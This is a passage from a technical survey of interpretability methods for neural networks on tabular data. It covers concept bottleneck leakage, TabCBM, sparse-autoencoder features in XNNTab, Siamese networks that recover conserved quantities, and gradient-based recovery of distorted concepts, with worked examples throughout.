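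Rounding the score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head removes this leak, but also the extra accuracy. Even rounded scores can leak if there are enough of them. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), an early study of leakage, reports that performance at first rose as the experimenters added more true-or-false concepts. They suggest that more random concepts let through more information about the input. Twenty true-or-false concepts have over a million possible combinations, enough to give almost every row of a large table its own code.

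The same study used synthetic numerical data to examine missing concepts. Each case had three hidden coordinates, and the label was 1 if at least two were positive. Six of the seven input columns were simple functions of single coordinates, such as w + sin w. The experimenters trained one model with all three concepts (whether each coordinate was positive) and another with only two. The two known concepts determine the label when they agree, which is half the time. When they disagree, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A model that uses only these two concepts can therefore reach at most 75% accuracy, and any accuracy above that must come from leakage.

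Leaked information can also become unreliable when the data changes. If the second hospital starts discharging older patients early, the age hidden in the dehydration score will cause the head to make wrong predictions. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) addresses this with MixCEM, a model that uses leaked information only for inputs that resemble the training data. This limits the harm but keeps the leak, so the concept scores are no easier to interpret.

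### Whether the layer is a bottleneck at all

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that these models are misnamed. In information theory, a bottleneck limits what a representation retains about the input. The loss of a concept bottleneck model only requires each neuron to predict its concept. This makes the neuron sufficient for the concept but not minimal, because it can also hold other information about the input.

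Mutual information makes the distinction precise. I(a; b) is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. At the second hospital, the score z reveals whether the patient is dehydrated, so I(z; c) is 1 bit, the most it can be for an evenly split yes-or-no concept. A minimal score would also satisfy

I(z; x | c) = 0,

so that once the concept is known, the score reveals nothing more about the row. Here the score still reveals whether the patient is over 75, which is another bit. The concept term in the joint loss rewards the first bit, and the label term rewards the second.

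Almudévar and colleagues propose the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, which adds a penalty for this extra information. The penalty pulls each neuron's value for a row towards a value that depends only on the concept. At the second hospital, it would pull the scores 0.1 and 0.4 closer together, and do the same for 0.6 and 0.9. An intervention can then correct a concept by setting its neuron to the value for the true answer, without using percentiles of the training data.

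The remedy cannot supply a missing concept. If dehydration is the only concept and there is no leakage, no model of the second hospital can have an average squared error below 2.25. Adding "over 75" to the concepts would bring the error back to zero, and this concept is easy to add when the table has an age column.

The penalty also depends on a strength that someone has to choose, so it is useful to measure how much leakage remains. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines two measures, both based on excess mutual information:

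- Concepts-task leakage is the information that the predicted concepts carry about the label beyond what the true concepts carry. At the second hospital, the score identifies all four lengths of stay, which is 2 bits, and the true concept provides 1 bit. The leakage is 1 bit.
- Interconcept leakage is the information that predicted concepts share with one another beyond what the true concepts share. If "over 75" were also a concept, it would be independent of dehydration in this hospital, but the dehydration score would reveal it completely. The leakage is again 1 bit.

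Each measure can miss something that the other detects. Only the first can detect age if it is not on the list of concepts, and only the second can detect information in a score about another concept that has no bearing on the label. Both need rows with true concept values. In a real table, the information must also be estimated from a limited number of rows, which becomes harder as the number of concepts grows.

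### Bottlenecks designed for tables

Little of this research concerns tables. Knab and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on concept bottleneck models from 2020 to 2025, 50 of them from 2025. Their three example applications are classifying photographs of rooms, judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews and generating images from text. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that these models are not restricted to one type of data but are often used to classify images. Large pretrained models can now label concepts such as "wooden table" in photographs without human annotation, but a row of laboratory values gives them less to recognise.

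The main design for tables is TabCBM, which Zarlenga, Shams and colleagues introduced in *TabCBM* (2023) along with what they describe as the first definition of a high-level concept in tabular data. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) summarises this definition as a nonlinear function of a subset of correlated columns. For each concept, TabCBM learns a mask that selects the columns and a score for each row. In the first medical table, a mask might select urea and creatinine, and the score might follow their ratio.

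The requirement that the columns be correlated is questionable. Urea and creatinine often rise together, so they would qualify. But the width and depth of building plots could be uncorrelated, and their product, the plot's area, would still be a concept that determines permits.

TabCBM can learn with partial concept labels or with none. Zarlenga and colleagues report that it matched or outperformed the best existing methods on synthetic and real tables. It also recovered known concepts from synthetic tables, including some modelled on single-cell RNA sequencing, where each row is a cell and each column records the activity of a gene. Such tables can have thousands of columns, and groups of genes often act together, which suits TabCBM because it looks for correlated subsets of columns.

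Experts could also improve TabCBM's predictions by correcting wrong concept scores. This is harder when the network discovered the concept without labels, because the concept has no name. An expert who sees a mask over urea and creatinine has to guess that the concept is dehydration before deciding whether a score of 0.2 is wrong for patient 3.

*Overlooked and Underutilized* objects that TabCBM's masks are "value-agnostic", meaning that they show which columns matter but not which values. A mask over urea and creatinine is the same whether the concept is high urea with normal creatinine, which suggests dehydration, or high values of both, which suggests kidney disease. The objection is fair to the mask but less fair to the whole model, because the concept's score depends on the values. Comparing patients with high and low scores could show which pattern the score follows.

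Another network avoids this problem by building concepts, such as "urea above normal, creatinine normal", from the reference ranges of laboratory tests. *Overlooked and Underutilized* points out that this works only in medicine, where such ranges exist. It describes both networks as preliminary attempts and adds that the field has no tabular datasets with well-defined true concepts for comparing them.

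### Intervening in an ordinary network

A bottleneck model has to be trained as one, so it can't explain what an already trained network computes. Koh and colleagues tried using linear probes to read the concepts from an ordinary network. On the knee X-rays, the probes' typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck. The researchers added that even an accurate probe would not show how to change the activations to alter only one concept.

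*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to make that change with concept labels for only a small validation set.

1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activations z of a hidden layer.
2. For a given row and the desired concept values c′, find new activations z′ that minimise λ · L_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′). The first term makes the probe agree with the desired concepts, and the second, a distance, keeps the new activations close to the original ones.
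3. Feed z′ to the rest of the network and read the new output.

For example, in the hand-made network for building plots, the two hidden neurons output (25, 9) for plot B, and a quarter of their difference is the area, 4. The nearest activations that give an area of 8 are (33, 1). With these, the rest of the network computes 8 − 6 = 2 instead of −2, so the plot now qualifies for a permit.

Laguna and colleagues define intervenability as the average drop in label error when the true concepts replace the network's own. They also use it as a training objective, fine-tuning only the layers after z so that corrected activations lead to better predictions.

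They tested the method on two kinds of synthetic tables, with ten simulations of each. In the first kind, the label depended on the columns only through the concepts. The results below are from before any intervention. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC reported for the fraud models. The Brier score measures the error of predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Model | Concept AUROC | Label AUROC | Label Brier score |
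|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, read with a linear probe | 0.716 | 0.686 | 0.460 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.837 | 0.713 | 0.410 |
| Ordinary network converted into a bottleneck model | 0.714 | 0.707 | 0.285 |
| Ordinary network fine-tuned for interventions | 0.716 | 0.695 | 0.285 |

The differences in label AUROC are small compared with the standard deviation between simulations, which was 0.04 to 0.05. The bottleneck model's advantage in predicting the concepts is much clearer. Correcting concepts improved both models' predictions, but the bottleneck model's improved far more. After fine-tuning, the ordinary network responded to corrections about as well as the bottleneck model, and a validation set 0.5% of the original size was enough for corrections to have a substantial effect.

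In the second kind of table, the concepts explained only part of the label. The ordinary network outperformed the bottleneck model because it could also use the remaining information in the columns. Fine-tuning it made concept corrections more effective and preserved this advantage. The converted network uses a probe to predict the concepts, then predicts the label from the probe's outputs alone. Correcting its concepts made its label predictions worse, and Laguna and colleagues suggest that leakage may be the cause.

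A successful intervention is better evidence than a successful probe because it shows that the edited activations affect the output, but it does not prove that the network uses the named concept. In the longer register, where most plots on sand were large, an edit towards "sand" would raise the output even though the network ignores soil.

On chest X-rays, correcting concepts did not help the ordinary networks. Laguna and colleagues suggest that these networks may not rely strongly on the findings that radiologists record. Fine-tuning made the corrections effective by changing how the later layers respond to them, so the fine-tuned network's response is weak evidence about how the original network reached its predictions.

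## Neurons that carry one quantity each

A neuron in a concept bottleneck model can predict its concept perfectly and still carry information about a second one, as the dehydration score at the second hospital carried information about age. Disentanglement is stricter because it requires each neuron to respond to only one concept and no other neuron to carry any information about that concept.

Rudin and colleagues write the condition for a concept c and a neuron in layer l as

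Signal(c, neuron) = Signal(c, l),

where Signal(c, x) is the signal about c that passes through x. Everything the layer holds about the concept has to pass through that one neuron and through no other. They don't give a formula for the signal. Mutual information is a natural choice, but two neurons with identical copies of a concept would then both satisfy the equation, so one also has to check that the other neurons carry nothing.

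The equation for dehydration allows its neuron to carry age as well. Applying the same condition to age, with a different neuron, prevents this. Both conditions can hold exactly only if the two concepts are unrelated in the data. If older patients are more often dehydrated, for example, even a neuron that carries only dehydration gives some information about age.

Rudin and colleagues recommend disentangled networks for images, text and time series. For tables, where each column already has a meaning, they generally favour simpler models such as sparse decision trees. But quantities such as a plot's area or the ratio of urea to creatinine often have no column, and a network that computes such a quantity may spread it across several neurons.

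### Why training leaves concepts mixed

The hand-made network for building plots is an example. Its hidden neurons compute (w + d)² and (w − d)². Let g₁ = w² + d², the square of the plot's diagonal, and g₂ = 2wd, twice its area. The neurons therefore compute g₁ + g₂ and g₁ − g₂.

| Plot | g₁ | g₂ | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| B | 17 | 8 | 25 | 9 |
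| C | 20 | 16 | 36 | 4 |
| D | 20 | 16 | 36 | 4 |

Plots A and B have the same area, but each neuron gives them different values. Neither neuron alone can be read as the area or the diagonal. The next layer still loses no information. It can compute the area, g₂/2, by subtracting a quarter of the second neuron from a quarter of the first. More generally, it can compute any weighted sum ag₁ + bg₂ as (a + b)/2 times the first neuron plus (a − b)/2 times the second.

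A network with mixed neurons can therefore make the same predictions as one with separate neurons, so training to minimise prediction error does not favour either network. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes some mixtures easier to learn than others, but it does not favour the quantities that people have names for. Rudin and colleagues show a neuron from an image network that responds strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings.

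*In Search of Grandmother Cells* notes that when a layer has fewer neurons than there are independent concepts to represent, the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so some neurons have to represent several concepts.

Uncorrelated neurons can still mix concepts. The covariance of g₁ + g₂ and g₁ − g₂ is the variance of g₁ minus the variance of g₂, which is zero when the two concepts have equal variance. Concept whitening, which Rudin and colleagues describe, decorrelates the layer and uses labelled examples of each concept to align neurons with the concepts. It leaves some neurons unconstrained to hold the remaining information. Because the method works with sets of examples, someone has to choose cut-offs for a continuous concept such as area.

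### Judging a pair of rows from one number

A layer with a single neuron has no second neuron to mix with. Wetzel, Melko and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks*, built such a layer into a Siamese network, which consists of two identical copies of one network. Each copy receives one row and reduces it to one number, f(x). The full network then computes

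F(x, x′) = sigmoid(w(f(x) − f(x′))² + b),

and training pushes F towards 0 if the rows belong together and towards 1 if they don't.

In one of their tables, each row gave the position and velocity of a particle orbiting a fixed centre. Two rows belonged together if they described the same particle at different times. The rows below are invented for illustration.

| Row | x | y | vₓ | v_y | Angular momentum, xv_y − yvₓ |
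|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle 1, earlier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Particle 1, later | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Particle 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Every column except the angular momentum changes as particle 1 moves. If f is the angular momentum, w = 8 and b = −4, the network outputs 0.02 for the two rows of particle 1 and 0.98 for a pair with one row from each particle. For the network to do well on many such pairs, f has to stay constant along each orbit and differ between orbits, which makes it a conserved quantity.

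Wetzel and colleagues trained the network on 50,000 matching pairs and made non-matching pairs by shuffling the second rows. It classified about 97% of the test pairs correctly. The output of its single neuron followed angular momentum closely and showed no correlation with energy, which is also conserved.

The design did not guarantee this outcome. A single neuron satisfies Rudin and colleagues' equation automatically, because its layer contains nothing else, but it can still combine concepts. For example, the sum of energy and angular momentum is also conserved and would distinguish the two particles in the table. The neuron may also store its concept in distorted form, such as its cube. Wetzel and colleagues note that a wider bottleneck can be more accurate but is harder to interpret, and they suggest decorrelating its neurons. Decorrelation would still allow mixtures like the one in the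 plot network.

### Reaching a second concept

To find another conserved quantity, Wetzel and colleagues simulated new orbits that all had the same angular momentum, so the neuron could no longer use it to tell particles apart. The retrained network reached about 99% accuracy, and its neuron now followed energy. But the new data can't show whether this neuron would also respond to changes in angular momentum.

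They did the same with electric and magnetic fields. Each row had six columns, and two rows belonged together if they described the same electromagnetic field as seen by observers in relative motion. The first network learned the dot product of the electric and magnetic fields. With the dot product held constant, the second network learned the difference between their squared strengths.

A third task had only one quantity to find. Its rows gave the time and place of an event, again for different observers, and the neuron learned the spacetime interval, a combination of time and distance on which all observers agree. Once every event had the same interval, test accuracy fell from about 92% to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This was the correct result because there is no other physical invariant for this case, but Wetzel and colleagues caution that a network too weak to learn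 an existing invariant would fail in the same way.

Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, trained similar networks on three rows at a time. The anchor x_A and the positive row x_P belong together, and the negative row x_N does not belong with them. The triplet loss is

L = max(D_P − D_N + α, 0),

where D_P is the squared difference between the outputs for the anchor and the positive row, D_N is the same for the anchor and the negative row, and α is a positive margin. The loss reaches zero once the negative row is farther from the anchor than the positive row by at least α. Without the margin, a network could reach zero loss by giving every row the same output.

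One of their tasks used 2 × 2 matrices, so each row of the table had four entries. The positive row was MAM⁻¹, where A is the anchor and M is a random invertible matrix. This changes the entries but preserves the trace, A₁₁ + A₂₂, and the determinant, A₁₁A₂₂ − A₁₂A₂₁.

| Row | A₁₁ | A₁₂ | A₂₁ | A₂₂ | Trace | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| Positive | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | −2 |
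| Negative | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative with the same trace | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

With α = 1, a neuron that outputs A₁₁ has a loss of 9 − 1 + 1 = 9 on the first three rows. A neuron that outputs the trace has a loss of max(0 − 4 + 1, 0) = 0, and so does one that outputs the determinant. The networks learned the trace, which is a sum and needs no nonlinearity.

Patel and Wetzel then gave all three matrices in each triplet the same trace. With the last row as the negative, a neuron that outputs the trace has a loss of 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, and rescaling its output cannot reduce this. A neuron that outputs the determinant still has a loss of zero, and the retrained network learned the determinant. They point out that one can repeat the procedure for any number of concepts, holding each one constant after finding it.

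This works well in a simulation, where the experimenter can generate rows with any trace or angular momentum. In a fixed table of patients, one can only select rows in which the first concept has nearly the same value. That leaves fewer rows, and the small remaining differences may still reveal the first concept. The method also requires a correct formula for the first concept and a table that shows which rows belong together, such as repeated measurements of the same patient.

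### Making long connections expensive

A different approach keeps the ordinary task of predicting a label and discourages neurons from mixing quantities by penalizing the size of the weights. Suppose one layer holds g₁ and g₂ separately and a later layer uses both. If the neurons in between carry one quantity each, they have two incoming and two outgoing connections, all with a weight of 1. If they carry g₁ + g₂ and g₁ − g₂ instead, they have four incoming connections with weights of 1 or −1 and four outgoing ones with weights of ½ or −½. The absolute values of the weights add up to 4 in the first case and 6 in the second, so the penalty favours separate neurons.

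Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced in *Seeing is Believing*, also takes the length of the connections into account. It gives each neuron a position in a plane, with one line of neurons per layer, and minimises

prediction error + λ Σ d|w|,

where the sum runs over all connections, w is a connection's weight, d is the distance between the neurons it joins, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Biases have a similar cost. From time to time, the procedure also swaps neurons within a layer if this brings strongly connected neurons closer together. A swap moves a neuron along with all its connections, so it doesn't change what the network computes.

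In one test, a network was trained to predict x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃ from four columns, so each label combined the same two products. The trained network contained two clearly separate, parallel modules, as expected if each computed one of the products.

Another test used the formula

y = √I, where I = (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)².

After training, one hidden layer had a single active neuron, whose output closely followed I. The penalty produced this bottleneck at the point where the formula has one, without anyone specifying I or making the layer narrow. The network was less accurate than an ordinary one, with a loss of 0.0013 compared with 0.00012.

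The penalty doesn't always leave one neuron per quantity. When Liu and colleagues trained a transformer to infer the slope of a line from one example, several neurons correlated with the slope, but no single neuron determined it. Pairs of neurons held information about it in nonlinear form. In a modular arithmetic task, changing the starting weights by about a millionth altered the connections in the later layers of the trained network. The networks for all these problems were small enough to draw in full on a page, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the method works at a larger scale.

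### Unmixing a layer with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder accepts that a layer is mixed and tries to rewrite its activations as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary. XNNTab applies this to tables. Elhadri and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network to predict the label. Let h be the activations of its last hidden layer and W the weights from that layer to the output.
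2. Train a sparse autoencoder on h. It computes feature activations s = ReLU(Mh + b) and reconstructs the layer as ĥ = Mᵀs, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The loss penalises both the reconstruction error and the size of the feature activations.
3. Freeze everything except W, and fine-tune W to predict the label from ĥ.
4. Merge the last two linear steps. Since Wĥ = WMᵀs, the output is W′s, with W′ = WMᵀ.

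Each entry of W′ is the weight of one feature for one class. For Adult, the table of census records, the last hidden layer has 32 neurons and the dictionary has 64 features, so W′ has 64 weights per class.

Suppose the dictionary for the plot network has the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) and no biases. For plot C, the activations (36, 4) become the features (28.3, 22.6), which are √2 times g₁ and g₂. The output weights (0.25, −0.25) become W′ = (0, 0.35). The diagonal feature therefore has no effect on the output, and the second feature contributes 0.35 × 22.6, or about 8, which is the plot's area.

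But the sparsity penalty would not lead to this dictionary. Its two features for plot C add up to 50.9, while a dictionary that copied the mixed neurons would have activations of 36 and 4, for a total of 40. The copy also has the smaller total for the other three plots. Separating the concepts would reduce the total if they rarely occurred together. For example, if g₁ were 20 and g₂ were 0, both mixed neurons would have activations of 20, for a total of 40, but the separated features would total 28.3.

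Sparse autoencoders became popular for language models, where sparsity is a natural fit because most topics are absent from any one passage. Sparsity is a less natural guide to concepts in tables, because every plot of land has an area and every patient has a urea-to-creatinine ratio. Elhadri and colleagues assume that the success of sparse autoencoders with language models carries over to tabular data.

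At this stage, the features are unnamed numbers. To describe one, Elhadri and colleagues collect the training rows that activate it most strongly and run Skope-rules, a program that searches for short combinations of conditions on columns. They require perfect precision, so no training row outside the group may satisfy the rule. Among the rules that qualify, they keep the one that covers the most rows in the group. They try five activation thresholds for each table and choose the one that yields rules for the most features.

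### Accuracy and length of explanations

The results below use macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages across classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. XGBoost is another version of boosted trees. The last two columns give averages for XNNTab.

| Table | Plain network | XGBoost | Decision tree | XNNTab | Conditions per rule | Active features per decision |
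|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 2.2 | 28.7 of 64 |
| Churn (bank customers) | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 1.8 | 33 of 64 |
| Credit (applicants) | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 2.9 | 19 of 57 |
| Spambase (emails) | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 3.0 | 3.3 of 10 |
| Covertype (forest cover) | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 2.2 | 115 of 175 |
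| Gesture (hand movements) | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 2.8 | 32 of 64 |
| Car (car ratings) | 0.955 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 2.2 | 27 of 88 |

Adding the autoencoder barely changed performance, with XNNTab scoring between 0.001 below and 0.008 above the plain network. XGBoost did better than XNNTab on six of the seven tables, most clearly on Covertype. XNNTab beat the decision tree on all seven, and by a wide margin on Gesture. The trees could be up to 20 levels deep, so even this interpretable baseline was not necessarily easy to read.

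Explanations are often long even though the individual rules are short. Explaining a decision on Spambase takes about 10 conditions, at about three per rule. On Covertype it takes about 250, from 115 features with 2.2 conditions each. The Covertype explanations are not sparse, since two thirds of the dictionary is active in an average decision.

### Testing the claim of full interpretability

Elhadri and colleagues call XNNTab fully interpretable because its prediction is a weighted sum of features with understandable meanings. The weighted sum gives the prediction exactly, but the meanings assigned to the features are only approximate.

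One Adult feature has the rule "female, aged 18 or under, working at most 24 hours a week". The feature is strongly active for 978 training rows, and the rule covers 236 of them, or 24%. Perfect precision means that the feature was strongly active for every training row that fits the rule. The rule does not describe the other 742 rows, which may include boys, older women or people with full-time jobs. Coverage reaches 82% for the best-covered features. On Spambase, coverage ranges from 31% to 56%.

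Some features have no rule. The full list for Spambase has rules for five of the ten features. Some features without rules never activate, which does no harm, but others contribute to predictions with no description.

Even a rule with full coverage would omit the size of the activation. A rule is either true or false for a row, but the model multiplies its weights by the activation's size, so someone who had only the rules and the weights could not reproduce its predictions. The F1 scores in the table are for the model with its actual activations.

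The features are not disentangled in Rudin and colleagues' sense either. Of the 15 Adult features that Elhadri and colleagues list, seven have rules requiring a capital gain above a threshold, which ranges from 14,682 to 34,569. Three others describe unmarried people with limited education, with upper age limits of about 38, 35 and 32. Information about capital gain, or about being young and unmarried, is therefore spread across several features, and someone who wants to know its total effect has to add up the effects of those features. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), an earlier paper on the method, notes that several rules are redundant and suggests pruning them.

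None of the seven tables comes with known intermediate concepts, so one can check whether a rule matches a feature's activations, but not whether the feature matches a quantity that determines income or forest cover. If the network relied on a product of two columns, Skope-rules would still return cut-offs on single columns, and that rule would look as readable as any other.

### Features of pretrained networks

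Another weakness of autoencoders is that they can function well without their features being reproducible, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns. If training a second autoencoder on the same network produces different features, the first list of discovered concepts is one of several possible descriptions of the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey that mostly covers non-tabular data, finds that directions trained on labelled examples outperform autoencoder features on benchmarks with named concepts. Autoencoders are therefore most useful when there is no list of concepts to test.

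*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* applied an autoencoder to a network pretrained on hospital records and used a language model to describe the features. The features formed a system of clinical concepts different from the standard classification of diseases. That network reads sequences of events, not tables, but TabPFN's features may also differ from existing lists of concepts, which is a reason to look beyond those lists.

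*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* studied three networks pretrained on gene activity data, which form a table with one row per cell. The features found by the autoencoders captured technical signals as well as biological ones, so a clear and consistent feature may not reflect anything about the cell itself. The three networks also encoded the information differently.

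*In Search of Grandmother Cells* found no neuron in TabPFN associated with only a single diagnosis code. The highest selectivity was 0.73, where 1 would mean an association with only one code on the list. The best match was statistically significant in two of four prediction tasks. The neuron with the highest score matched congenital malformations, but the columns most closely related to its activity in patients with these malformations were earlier intensive-care admissions, heart rate and an underactive thyroid. The label "congenital malformations" may therefore poorly describe what the neuron computes.

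On tables with the label a·b + c, Gupta and colleagues used probes that looked for directions instead of neurons. The probes could read a, b, c and the product a·b from the activations that TabPFN uses to form its answer. These quantities seem to occupy different directions in the same set of neurons, much as area and the diagonal do in the plot network. The probes could also read the final answer by layer 5, about three layers before TabPFN's output step could extract it. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) trained a decoder to recover which columns cause which others, and found this information concentrated in the middle layers, like the product a·b.

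A pretrained network may also make its prediction without representing the concept as a quantity. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* that different families of these networks predict by comparing the new row with the labelled ones in different ways. In some, the prediction is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by similarity. Such a network could correctly predict that a new plot has a permit because the most similar plots have permits. Area would then affect which plots count as similar, but no single neuron would have to carry it.

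## Recovering a concept that a neuron stores in distorted form

Even a neuron that carries a single concept can be hard to read, because training rarely fixes the scale on which it stores that concept. The Siamese network for orbiting particles, for example, would also have worked if its neuron had stored the cube or the exponential of angular momentum. Wetzel writes the general case as

f(x) = φ(g(x)),

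where g is the concept, f is the neuron's output and φ is an unknown invertible function, the distortion. An invertible function never gives the same output for two different inputs, so f keeps all the information in g.

The obvious way to find g is to fit a formula to the neuron's values. Wetzel and colleagues did this for their Siamese networks with polynomials of increasing degree. For the events seen by moving observers, a weighted sum of the columns explained almost none of the variation in the neuron's output, while a second-degree polynomial explained 98.9% of it. The fitted formula was approximately

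88(−t² + x² + y² + z²) − 60.

The part in brackets is the spacetime interval. The 88 and the −60 have no physical meaning, and Wetzel and colleagues suggest retraining from a different random start to see which coefficients keep the same ratios.

The fit worked because φ was close to a straight line. Suppose instead that the concept is g = x₁² + 2x₂² and the neuron outputs ln(1 + g). A polynomial fitted to small values of g would start

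x₁² + 2x₂² − ½x₁⁴ − 2x₁²x₂² − 2x₂⁴,

which obscures the concept, and adding more terms of this series would not help once g exceeds 1. A search that could use logarithms might find the exact formula, but the distortion in a trained network usually has no short formula at all. Patel and Wetzel plotted neurons against the concepts they were known to have learned. The plots were almost straight for the trace of a matrix and curved for most other concepts. They suspect that the literature over-represents straight cases, because other methods of interpretation fail on the curved ones.

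### Functions that carry the same information

Wetzel's solution is to look for any function that carries the same information as the neuron, instead of a formula for its values. The neuron contains all the information about g if one can reconstruct g from f, and it contains nothing else if one can reconstruct f from g. Both hold when an invertible φ connects them. The functions that qualify form the set

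H̃_g = { f : f(x) = φ(g(x)) for some invertible φ },

where f, g and φ all have derivatives without jumps. Wetzel calls this an equivalence class.

If g is the area of a building plot, wd, the class includes wd − 6, ln(wd) and 1/(wd). It also includes (wd)², because areas are never negative and different areas therefore have different squares. It excludes w + d, which is 4 for plot A and 5 for plot B although both have an area of 4. Any member of the class is an acceptable answer, so a search can return the one with the shortest formula.

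### How gradients remove the distortion

Testing directly whether a candidate belongs to the class would mean finding a φ for it, which is slow. Gradients avoid this. By the chain rule, the derivative of f with respect to column i is

∂f/∂xᵢ = φ′(g(x)) · ∂g/∂xᵢ.

The factor φ′(g(x)), the slope of the distortion, is the same for every column of a given row. The whole gradient is therefore

∇f = φ′(g)∇g.

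The distortion can lengthen, shorten or reverse the gradient of g, but it can't otherwise change the gradient's direction. Dividing each gradient by its length removes the changes in length.

For f = ln(1 + g), the slope φ′(g) is 1/(1 + g). The slope is 1/4 at the row (1, 1), where g is 3, and 1/7 at the row (2, 1), where g is 6.

| Row | g = x₁² + 2x₂² | f = ln(1 + g) | ∇g | ∇f | Normalised gradient of g and f |
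|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1.39 | (2, 4) | (0.5, 1) | (0.45, 0.89) |
| (2, 1) | 6 | 1.95 | (4, 4) | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.71, 0.71) |

At plot C, which is 20 metres wide and 40 deep, the gradient of the area is (4, 2), so a little extra width adds twice as much area as the same extra depth. The gradient's direction gives this ratio, which is the same whether a neuron stores the area, its square or its logarithm.

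*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) had already used the same idea to find a formula for a measured quantity, training a network on the measurements only to obtain gradients. In that version, the normalised gradients are equal up to sign, and the measure of error ignores the sign. Wetzel's version requires the normalised gradients to be equal, which excludes distortions that decrease, such as 1/(wd). For such a distortion, a search under Wetzel's rule returns the concept with its sign reversed. This happened when Patel and Wetzel recovered the determinant of a matrix as A₁₂A₂₁ − A₁₁A₂₂.

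For two columns, gradients can even be enough to work out the concept by hand. Udrescu and colleagues test whether the ratio of the two derivatives splits into a part that depends on one column and a part that depends on the other. For a neuron that stores the area in any distorted form, the ratio is

(∂f/∂w) / (∂f/∂d) = d/w = (1/w) / (1/d).

It splits, so f is a function of a sum a(w) + b(d), with slopes a′ = 1/w and b′ = 1/d. Integrating the slopes gives ln w + ln d = ln(wd), the logarithm of the area.

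### Wetzel's proof of the converse

If f and g share the same information, their gradients are parallel. A search that matches gradients needs the converse, that parallel gradients guarantee shared information. Wetzel offers a proof for a region D of possible rows that is compact and simply connected. Compact means that D is bounded and includes its own edge, and simply connected means that it is in one piece without holes. The argument runs as follows:

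1. Because the gradients are parallel, write ∇f = φ′(g)∇g. This defines φ′ as the ratio between them.
2. Take any two rows in D and join them by a path x(t), with ẋ the direction and speed of travel.
3. The output f changes along the path at the rate ∇f · ẋ, so its total change is ∫ ∇f · ẋ dt.
4. Substitute step 1 to get ∫ φ′(g) ∇g · ẋ dt. Since ∇g · ẋ is the rate at which g changes, this equals ∫ φ′(g) dg, or φ(g) at the end of the path minus φ(g) at the start.
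5. The output f therefore changes exactly as φ(g) does. Exchanging f and g gives the inverse of φ.

In the table above, moving from (1, 1) to (2, 1) raises g from 3 to 6. Integrating 1/(1 + g) over this range gives ln 7 − ln 4 = 0.56, which matches the rise in f from 1.39 to 1.95.

The equivalence fails in both directions without further conditions. In arguing that shared information implies parallel gradients, Wetzel assumes that an invertible φ never has zero slope. But t³ is invertible and has zero slope at t = 0. If a neuron outputs (wd − 6)³, its gradient is zero for every plot of exactly 600 square metres, while the gradient of the area is not. The inverse of t³, the cube root, has no finite slope at zero, so wd − 6 is not in the class that Wetzel defines for its cube. Requiring φ to have a non-zero slope everywhere fixes both problems. In practice, few rows lie exactly on such a surface,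 but rows near it have small gradients, whose directions are more sensitive to rounding errors.

### Parallel gradients without shared information

The other gap is more serious. Parallel gradients guarantee only that ∇f = k(x)∇g, where the ratio k(x) may differ from row to row. Step 1 of the proof replaces k(x) with φ′(g), which assumes that the ratio is the same for all rows with the same value of g.

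Whether the value of g determines the value of f depends on the level sets of g, the sets of rows on which g has a given value. A gradient is perpendicular to the level set through its row, as the University of Sydney's *tangents and normals* shows from the chain rule, so ∇g · ẋ is zero on a path that stays within a level set. Since ∇f = k(x)∇g, ∇f · ẋ is also zero, and f is constant along the path. But if a level set consists of separate pieces, no such path connects them, and f can have a different value on each piece.

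Suppose g is the height of a landscape with two hills. Above the pass between the hills, each contour line is two separate loops. Now let f equal g except on the upper part of one hill, where f rises faster. The contour lines of f have the same shapes as those of g, and the two gradients point in the same direction everywhere. But two points with the same value of g, one on each hill, can have different values of f.

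A simple product can behave in the same way. Let g = x₁x₂, where both columns range from −2 to 2. Then g is high where the columns are both positive or both negative. Let f = g + g² where both columns are negative, and f = g elsewhere.

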